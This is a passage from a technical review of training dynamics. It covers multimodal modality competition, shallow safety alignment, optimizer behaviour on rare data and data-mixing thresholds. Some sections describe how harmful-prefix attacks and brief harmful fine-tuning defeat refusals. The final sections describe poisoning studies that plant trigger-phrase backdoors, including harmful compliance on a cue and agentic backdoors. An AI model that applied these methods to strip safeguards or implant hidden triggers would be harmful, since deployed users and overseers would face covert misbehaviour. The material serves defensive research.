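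Kleinman and colleagues avoided this by first training the network to fill in hidden patches of both frames, which rewards using one frame to reconstruct the other. After brief ordinary training on the action labels, early disruption had little effect on the result. They concluded that networks should train on all modalities together from the start, because encoders trained separately may never learn what the combination adds.

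Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, found the opposite on CREMA-D, a set of video clips in which actors express emotions. They trained each encoder separately before joint training. Extending the visual encoder's separate training from 1 epoch to 100, while keeping the sound encoder's at 5, raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Some of the gain may come simply from more training on the images. But Tang and colleagues also extended the proof by Huang and colleagues to show that a well-chosen amount of separate training reduces the bound on test error from order $1/K$ to order $1/K^2$. Too much separate training on one modality reverses which one dominates.

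The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A face and a voice can each reveal an emotion, so encoders trained separately can learn most of what they need. A single frame doesn't show motion, so separate training provides no signal for learning it.

### Slowing the dominant modality

Gradient modulation tries to correct the imbalance during joint training. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) introduced a version called OGM. At each step, OGM compares how well the network predicts the correct labels from each modality's features, then shrinks the gradient for the stronger encoder and leaves the other unchanged. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) explains that OGM shrinks the gradient more as the gap grows, which slows training overall and gives the weaker encoder more time to learn.

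Random variation in gradients between batches can help a network generalize, but shrinking a gradient also shrinks this variation. OGM-GE, an extended version of OGM, therefore adds noise back. Its accuracy was 61.9% on CREMA-D and 62.3% on another set of clips with sound, compared with 59.0% and 61.1% for OGM alone. Both versions did better than ordinary joint training.

OGM works only with late fusion, because it needs to separate the modalities' contributions to the output. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, estimate the contributions by replacing one input at a time with zeros. If $\phi$ is the network's output, the contribution of the first modality is

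$$\phi^1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x^1,x^2) - \phi(0,x^2) + \phi(x^1,0)\right]$$

Adaptive gradient modulation (AGM) estimates the first modality's contribution by averaging what it adds when the second is present and what the network outputs from the first alone. It turns these contributions into a strength score for each modality and multiplies that modality's gradient by $e^{-\alpha(r-\tau)}$, where $r$ is the modality's current strength relative to the others, $\tau$ is a running average of $r$, and $\alpha$ sets how large the correction is. A modality that is stronger than usual therefore gets a smaller update.

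Li and colleagues also devised a measure of competition that comes close to a direct test for crowding out. They train a network on one modality alone, with the same settings, and then fit a linear function of the joint network's features to the single-modality network's outputs. The measure is the share of variation in those outputs that the linear function misses. In joint networks, competition usually affected one modality less, although that modality didn't always dominate the predictions. AGM improved accuracy mainly by making networks rely more on the more informative modality, not by making them use all modalities equally.

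Fernando and colleagues address this more directly by adding a separate loss for each modality and penalizing the modality furthest from the best loss it could reach alone. In their linear example, the network then learns both modalities at similar rates.

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, September 2026) casts doubt on much of this work. It compares four balancing methods on two sets of opinion videos, MOSI and MOSEI, using the same network throughout. The learning rate was tuned for each method, and results were averaged over five runs. PMR reweights the loss for each modality, and ReconBoost trains the encoders in turn. The figures are accuracies in percent.

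| Training method | MOSI, sound and video | MOSI, text and video | MOSEI, sound and video | MOSEI, text and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 54.9 | 74.4 | 32.6 | 44.0 |
| OGM-GE | 52.5 | 73.5 | 32.4 | 43.6 |
| AGM | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.7 | 44.2 |
| PMR | 51.5 | 75.5 | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| ReconBoost | 47.3 | 74.8 | 33.1 | 44.8 |
| Separate training, then joint | 51.5 | 75.7 | 32.6 | 45.2 |

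No balancing method beat ordinary joint training in all four columns. AGM and ReconBoost each beat it in three by less than a point, but in the fourth AGM scored about one point lower and ReconBoost almost eight points lower. ReconBoost's gain on MOSEI with text and video disappeared when Kaffeza and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent. Separate training followed by joint training did best with text and video, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' results.

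Kaffeza and colleagues argue that the balancing methods are wrong to infer a modality's usefulness from how well it fits the training data, because a modality can fit quickly and contribute little to predictions on new data. Speech researchers had a similar problem in the 1990s when they combined sound with video of the speaker's lips and found that likelihoods were an unreliable guide to how much to trust each. The linear example above supports the argument, since an input's scale can determine how fast a network learns it. Measuring the contributions on a small held-out set made the measurements more stable but didn't produce consistent gains.

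The experiments cast less doubt on the earlier results on CREMA-D. In the opinion videos, text alone gives most of the answer, and sound and video may have carried little extra information. All the encoders also worked from fixed features that other models had extracted. Balancing could still help where a neglected modality carries a lot of information and its encoder has to learn from raw data.

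### Modality preference in current models

Omni-modal language models accept text, images and sound in one prompt. Researchers test which modality a model relies on by giving it inputs that disagree. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 1,000 examples in which the text, image and sound each supported a different multiple-choice answer. Eight of the models chose the image's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's answer in 7%. Every model chose the sound's answer in less than 21% of cases. Earlier models that accepted only text and images tended to favor text.

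*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pointed out a flaw in such tests. The picture is usually a photograph of the thing itself, while the text is a statement about it, so a model that favors pictures may be favoring direct evidence over statements. The paper therefore used 8,000 examples in which the picture could be a photograph, for example of a dog, or an image of a written sentence about a dog. The sound could be a bark or a spoken sentence. It tested five models under all four combinations, and the picture was the most common basis for the answer in 18 of the 20 cases.

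The form of the evidence still had a large effect. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the picture 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a written sentence. The effect was reversed for sound, where spoken sentences had more influence than real-world recordings. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed spoken sentences 25.4% of the time and real-world recordings 0.9%. Piao and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from how developers train the encoders. Image encoders usually learn from photographs, while many sound encoders start out as speech recognizers.

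Neither study shows that modality competition caused these preferences. They measure which input a finished model follows, and a model could have an excellent sound encoder and still follow pictures more often. Developers also usually train the encoders separately, then add them to the language model in stages. Testing whether joint training weakened the sound encoder would require comparing it with the same encoder trained on sound alone, as Huang and colleagues did with smaller networks.

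### What corresponds to safety data

In all the joint-training experiments, the modalities share every example and its label. As with gradient starvation, most safety data doesn't meet this condition, because its prompts are separate from the other data. The model might start learning refusal late, but it would still have a gradient to learn from, so Huang and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect a lasting deficit.

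However, a model that accepts both images and text can meet the condition. If the text alone reveals nearly every harmful request in its safety data, the model can learn to refuse from the text, so little error remains for learning to recognize harm in pictures. It might later comply when a harmless-sounding question comes with a picture that makes the request dangerous. Examples in which only the picture reveals the harm would restore the missing gradient for recognizing harm in pictures.

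The critical-period experiments show that a network can fail to recover from an early imbalance even when later data is balanced. This finding is harder to apply to the question of whether to add safety data early. The two inputs in those experiments always competed to predict the same label, and the networks started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal by the time most safety training begins.

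The criticism of gradient modulation would also apply to safety training if developers used training loss to decide how much weight to give safety data. A model can quickly lower its safety loss by learning to predict stock refusals to familiar requests, yet still answer harmful requests that use new wording. A method that gave more weight to whichever task had the highest loss would then reduce the weight on safety too early. Measuring refusals on held-out requests with different wording would better estimate what the model still has to learn.

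## When the opening words of an answer satisfy the safety loss

The first few words of an answer usually show whether it is a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to a benchmark of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a model has written such an opening, it needs little safety training to finish the refusal, because text that begins "I cannot" rarely goes on to comply with the request. Qi and colleagues showed this with the base model, which had no chat or safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

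Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing only the opening. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment.

### How deep the changes go

To measure depth, researchers give the base model and the safety-trained model the same partial answer and compare their predictions for the next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical:

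$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before position $t$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. Qi and colleagues measured this divergence on harmful answers and found that, in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The models' behavior was consistent with this pattern. The Llama chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

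They also measured gradients by position in the reverse process, where fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers removes the safety training. The gradients were largest at the opening tokens, and six steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. After a full run the rate was 88.9%, but it was only 4.6% with a modified loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values.

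In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They also counted base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful requests had about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests.

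Bach and colleagues interpret base-favored tokens as signs of incomplete safety learning, but the counts don't clearly support this. Probabilities sum to one, so some tokens must be base-favored wherever the two models differ, and a lower count could mean only that the models differ less. Most of the common base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting. The counts also came from comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

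### Why the later tokens learn so little

In SFT, each token of the example answer has its own loss, and the model predicts it from the correct preceding tokens. Suppose the example is "I cannot help with that". Before training, the model gives "I" a probability of 2% and, given "I cannot", gives "help" a probability of 90%. The error factor is one minus the probability, so it is 0.98 for "I" and 0.10 for "help", and "I" receives about ten times as much gradient. The training example supplies "I cannot" from the first step, so "help" is easy to predict even before the model has learned the opening.

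Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradients from those tokens are at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the learning rate is also small enough for the number of training steps, the trained model's predictions after that position stay close to the base model's.

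Lyu and colleagues also measured these probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out. There are also far more later tokens than opening ones. In a 300-token refusal with an average error factor of 0.5, the factors add up to about 150, much more than a few opening tokens can contribute.

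Small gradients therefore can't fully explain why SFT is shallow. A better explanation is that the gradients on later tokens adjust the wording of an answer that is already a refusal, and never train the model to stop partway through a harmful one. As Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then refuse, so ordinary safety data doesn't include them.

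Bach and colleagues offer another explanation, that early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss. They support it with differences in the models' outputs rather than measured gradients. The argument would apply to any long answer, so it doesn't explain anything specific to refusals.

In RL, the model learns from its own answers. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes training that minimizes expected harm while keeping the model close to the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

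$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance is zero if the choice of the next token doesn't change the expected harm. For example, suppose half of a model's answers open with a refusal and stay harmless, while the other half open with compliance and end up harmful. The opening settles the outcome, so later positions contribute nothing to this gradient. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, and once the model nearly always refuses, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

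Young also identifies a problem with using KL divergence to measure depth. All positions share the same parameters, so training on the opening can alter later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. A high divergence late in an answer is therefore weak evidence of deeper safety unless the model also becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful opening.

### Where preference optimization loses its gradient

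Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference tuning. For safety, it trains on pairs of a safe answer $y^s$ and a harmful answer $y^h$ to the same request. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\beta$ is a constant and

$$M = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h \mid x)}$$

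The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference tuning. The error factor $1/(1+e^{\beta M})$ scales the gradient for the whole pair. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that this factor shrinks once the gap between the two answers is large enough, even if the refusal itself is still unlikely.

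The same factor can also make DPO shallow, because $M$ adds up the changes at every token. If $\beta = 0.5$, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and changes at the two opening tokens alone raise $M$ to 10, then $\beta M = 5$ and every token in both answers gets about 75 times less gradient than at the start of training. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has zero probability but the rest would still follow with certainty if that token were supplied.

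Zhao and colleagues found that after a harmful opening, DPO left safe tokens with an even lower probability than in the original model. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that this can happen when the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers overlap strongly, because lowering the probability of the rejected answer can then also lower that of the preferred one. The data may add to the problem, since *Shallow Preference Signals* found that what distinguishes the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

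### Training on later tokens

The main fix is to add recovery examples, each made up of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The model trains only on the refusal, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$, where $x$ is the request, $h_{\le k}$ is the harmful opening, and $r$ is the refusal. The model would otherwise tend to continue the harmful text, so the refusal is unlikely and its first tokens have a large gradient.

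Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests in this way, along with harmless instructions. They set $k$ to zero half the time and to between 1 and 100 otherwise. The fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 57.0% to 4.5% when the answer started with 40 harmful tokens. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

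Lyu and colleagues tested whether the new situations mattered or only the extra training did. They trained three copies of a chat model with the same safety dataset and the same weight on the safety loss. The first learned from plain refusals, the second from refusals that follow a 50-token harmful opening, and the third from refusals that follow 50 harmful tokens inserted partway through a refusal. For the third copy, they chose from 32 insertion points the one where the model was most inclined to continue the harmful text. The figures are percentages of harmful answers.

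| Training examples | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful insertion, 25 tokens | Harmful insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusal after harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusal after harmful insertion | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training on more plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training it to recover from harmful openings helped much less when the harmful text came later in the answer, so the recovery it learned was partly tied to where that text appeared.

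Zhao and colleagues changed the loss as well as the data. Their method, DOOR, uses an SFT loss on recovery examples and a separate loss that makes harmful answers less likely. The refusal's gradient no longer depends on its lead over the harmful answer, so it fades only when the refusal itself becomes likely. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives token $t$ of the refusal a weight of

$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

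where $\pi^*$ is a safer model, in practice one trained with DPO, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights vary. Words such as "cannot" after a harmful opening then tend to count for more. All the trained models in the table used recovery examples, and the figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, harmful answers after harmful opening | Gemma 2 2B, same test | Llama 3 8B, harmful answers in long conversations | Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmless requests |
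|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 34.6 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 6.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 0.9 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 0.5 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT on recovery examples. DPO gained less from them, as the analysis of its gradient predicts. In a separate comparison, SFT, DPO and DOOR all did significantly worse without recovery examples. On Llama, no method made much difference to the long conversations, which built up to a harmful request over several turns. The training data didn't cover conversations of this kind.

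Other repairs work without recovery examples. Bach and colleagues penalized tokens favored by the base model and trained the model to imitate a version of itself with its differences from the base model exaggerated. The rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organized preference training into stages. Its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100. Total suppression also roughly tripled, so the method seems to have strengthened training throughout the answer rather than shifting it toward later tokens.

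Young proposes a penalty for failing to begin a refusal after a harmful opening. In theory, a penalty of strength 5 would raise the probability of a refusal token from 1% to 60%. But if the base model gave that token a probability of 0.0001%, the same penalty would raise it to only 0.015%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision near the start of the answer. It replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request, which controls the rest of the answer.

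### How far the analogy with gradient starvation holds

The weakness here comes from one part of the safety signal limiting another, not from crowding out by other tasks. A model trained on refusals alone would have the same weakness, because removing mathematics or code from the training mixture wouldn't add examples of recovery.

Even as an analogy, starvation fits SFT only loosely, because each token has its own loss and pretraining had already made the later tokens easier to predict. The results from Lyu and colleagues suggest poor coverage, since the same refusals worked far better when they came after harmful text.

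DPO fits the analogy better than SFT does, because all the tokens in a pair share one error factor, much as two features in one example do in the starvation theorem. The results from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this, but SFT and DPO also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would leave the opening tokens out of $M$ and check whether the model then learned more from DPO about the later tokens.

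A model can still recognize harm late in an answer even when its safety behavior there is weak. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into partly finished answers. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer got longer. The distinction was much less clear at the answer's ordinary tokens.

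Bach and colleagues found that small differences in the output can matter too. They amplified the differences between the aligned and base models at each step of writing an answer. This cut the rate of harmful answers after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, which would be hard to explain if safety training had affected only the first four tokens. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that existing methods wrongly assume a model will implicitly learn to reason about safety while it learns to refuse. If the model can already recognize harm, recovery training mainly has to connect that recognition to a refusal, which may be why just 256 requests made such a difference.

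## Rare examples in large data mixtures

Whether a model learns a signal depends on its rarity, but also on the optimizer, how much the model has to store, and what the rest of the data teaches in the same contexts. Training on only 256 harmful requests taught one model to recover from a harmful opening, while other models saw the same biographies thousands of times and memorized almost none of them.

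### How optimizers treat rare classes

Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Most words are rare, but the rare words together make up a large part of the text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model and measured its loss separately for common and rare tokens. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare ones, while Adam made progress on all of them.

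They then reproduced the gap between Adam and gradient descent with images, where the two optimizers usually perform about equally. Half of the data was ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each. The other half was about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the artificial classes, while Adam made progress on both halves.

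A toy problem explains the difference. Give each class its own parameter $w_k$ and the loss $w_k^2/2$, and weight that loss by the class's frequency $\pi_k$. The best value of each parameter is zero. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the parameter is

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

If one class is a thousand times rarer than another, its parameter takes about a thousand times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. A higher learning rate would speed up the rare class but make training unstable for the common one. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Frequency doesn't change the sign, so the model learns both classes equally fast.

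Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier in which each class has its own input direction. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$. Under sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on $\pi_k$.

The product $\pi_k t$ is effectively the number of exposures to the class. In this problem, gradient descent therefore learns a rare class as well as it would learn that class alone, given the same number of exposures and the same learning rate. It learns the rare class slowly because examples are scarce, not because other classes crowd it out.

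Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how the number of training steps needed grows with vocabulary size. Under Zipf's law, it grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent, but only with the square root of vocabulary size for sign descent. This makes sign descent about 100 times faster at typical vocabulary sizes. When word frequencies fall off more steeply than in Zipf's law, a few common words account for most of the loss, and sign descent no longer has this advantage.

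These proofs favor sign descent by giving each class its own parameters. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a matrix that stores facts as links between vectors. Sign descent can learn all the facts evenly if their vectors use separate coordinates. But for some vectors that share coordinates, the model can be almost certain of the best-learned fact while still giving the worst-learned one a probability near zero. Adam therefore protects rare items less when they share parameters with common ones, as tasks in a language model do.

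Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient into independent directions with a singular value decomposition, $USV^T$, then replaces the gradient with $UV^T$, which gives every direction the same strength. In the memory model, each fact corresponds to one direction, and the direction's strength in the gradient depends on the fact's frequency. Muon therefore learns common and rare facts at about the same rate. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for facts whose vectors don't overlap.

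Wang and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter language model on questions about fictional people, some of whom appeared up to 32,768 times as often as the rarest. Every optimizer did well on the people who appeared often. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rare ones, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found a similar advantage for Muon on images when some classes had 20 times as many examples as others, especially early in training.

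Muon's advantage may be mostly speed. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, studied a memory with more facts than dimensions, so the facts must overlap. A matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can store about $d^2$ facts. If the $i$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, one step of Muon stores about the $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$ most common facts, and one step of gradient descent stores about the $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ most common. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 facts for Muon and 10 for gradient descent. Both methods store the most common facts first, and in a simplified analysis of later steps, both approach the same limit of about a million facts.

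Muon may also have drawbacks. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), models trained with Muon memorized corrupted text better than models trained with Adam, but memorized normal text worse. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that small models pretrained with Muon on 19.2 billion tokens or more forgot more during later fine-tuning than models pretrained with a variant of Adam. That would be a problem for safety data that comes early in training.

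### A critical mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found crowding out in the strict sense. They wrote biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with web text. They counted an attribute as memorized if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

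When a model with 70 million parameters was trained on data that included 320,000 biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero at mixing ratios up to 25% and rose steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and a set of 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was still near zero at a mixing ratio of 30% but reached 80% at a ratio of 40%.

Longer training hardly helped. At a ratio of 40%, the larger model saw each biography about 100 times. At a ratio of 20%, in a run four times as long, it saw each one about 200 times but memorized almost nothing. The smaller model failed at 20% even after about 3,000 exposures, although at higher ratios it had begun to memorize biographies after fewer than 500. Both models memorized less at 20% despite seeing each biography more often, so a lack of exposure can't explain the failure.

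The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy also shows when scarcity alone no longer explains slow learning and crowding out begins. If only exposure mattered, halving the mixing ratio would double the number of steps. For the smaller model, this was roughly true at ratios above 40%. At lower ratios, the number of steps grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

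Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who wants the most value from limited space. Let $M$ be the model's capacity in bits and $F(M)$ the lowest loss it can reach on web text with that capacity. Let $r$ be the mixing ratio and $p$ the frequency of each fact within the biographies. An extra bit spent on the biographies lowers the total loss by $rp$, and an extra bit spent on web text lowers it by $(1-r)\,|F'(M)|$. The biographies are worth storing only if

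$$rp > (1-r)\,|F'(M)|$$

All the biographies have the same frequency, so they all become worth storing at the same point, which makes the change abrupt. Web text offers many patterns of decreasing value. If its loss follows the usual power law, $F(M) = C + AM^{-a}$, then for small $r$ the critical ratio is approximately

$$r_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{aA}{p\,M^{a+1}}$$

The model may have plenty of room for the biographies and still not store them. Gu and colleagues cite a measured capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for the smaller model. If a biography contains about 50 bits of information, all 320,000 need only 16 million bits. The model uses its capacity for web text instead because that reduces the training loss more per bit stored.

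A test of the power law used models of several sizes, trained on a mixture in which 10,000 biographies, appearing at different frequencies, together made up 1% of the data. The minimum frequency at which a model learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, close to the 1.283 that the theory predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. The models learned biographies at a ratio of only 1%, which also shows that the earlier thresholds of around 30% depend on the number of facts and the size of the model.

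The theory implies that a model may learn more from less data. Discarding some biographies while keeping the mixing ratio the same makes each remaining one appear more often. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the 1.28 million biographies, accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, it was still near zero. Rewriting facts in a compact form also helped, because each fact then took fewer tokens and could appear more often.

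Other work also finds that common information takes priority. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes structured knowledge and random facts as competing for one information budget, with random facts often getting what is left over. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall in existing language models depends on model size and on how common the topic is, though the study couldn't vary the two independently.

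Models do sometimes learn rare facts, however. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a small model trained at ordinary numerical precision recalled between 58% and 84% of the facts it had seen eight times, depending on the random seed. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. The 3,000 failed exposures are therefore evidence about one small model and one mixture, and don't establish how much repetition a fact needs in general.

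### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The knapsack theory describes the best possible model of a given size but not how training produces it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in a simple network that has several tasks and room for a limited number of shared features. It defines a feature's utility as the frequency of its task times the amount by which the feature improves that task, and proves that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility.

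Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the $j$-th feature of either task improves it by $1/j^2$. The common task's first five features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall, so a network needs room for at least five features to keep it.

In these experiments, small networks started to learn the rare task each time it appeared, but updates from the common tasks then erased that progress. Larger networks kept more of it between exposures and could build on it. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, its error on them is small, so their gradients are also small and mostly leave the rare task's features undisturbed. The rare task benefits when these gradients shrink because it has its own examples, unlike a weak feature in gradient starvation.

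Huang and colleagues also added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and gradients for different tasks interfered less in these models.

### A near-constant number of documents

Rare examples do not seem to get crowded out in experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest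 model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary data as the smallest, but they may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing. To separate the effects of model size and data, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the planted documents worked about equally well. In a stronger test, they fine-tuned a chat model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. The success rate depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even as the number of harmless ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

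In a separate experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned from planted examples to switch languages after a cue, but further training on ordinary data slowly weakened the behavior. How fast it faded varied with how the planted examples had been spread through training, even though the success rate had initially been nearly perfect in every case.

Later work shows that the number of planted examples needed to teach a behavior isn't always constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer someone named Michael in German. With 100,000 ordinary examples in the mix, an 8-billion-parameter model learned this from 500 planted examples but not from 400. Adding more ordinary data to those 500 weakened the effect once training batches averaged fewer than one planted example. With 1,500 planted examples, the behavior's highest rate stayed between 42% and 62%, even with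 400,000 ordinary ones. A smaller model trained only on planted examples never showed the behavior with 15,000 of them, even after longer training, but it did with more.

The number of planted documents needed can also be far higher for a more complex behavior, a possibility Souly and colleagues had left open. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a harmful behavior to use when acting as an agent. After SFT, the model showed the behavior at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5% of prompts when planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and on 0.8% of prompts when they made up 0.01% (50,000 documents). These are single runs, and SFT may have removed some of what the model had learned.

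### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the model and its data grow together. By Gu and colleagues' measured power law, the frequency a fact needs falls with model size to the power 1.152. Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the required number of exposures would change as

$$M \times M^{-1.152} = M^{-0.152}$$

This is a drop of only about a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. So the capacity theory predicts a nearly constant number of documents in the main pretraining experiment, if its power law applies to this kind of lesson.

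A change in model size doesn't explain the fine-tuning result, because the model's size stayed the same in that experiment. If the planted examples had needed to make up a constant share of the data, 100 times as much ordinary data would have required 100 times as many of them.

One reason for the difference is that the 250 documents all teach the same rule, while each of the 320,000 biographies needs its own set of exposures because seeing one doesn't help the model learn another. The rule takes up little capacity and improves the model's predictions in every document that contains the phrase, so the improvement per bit of capacity is large even though the phrase is rare.

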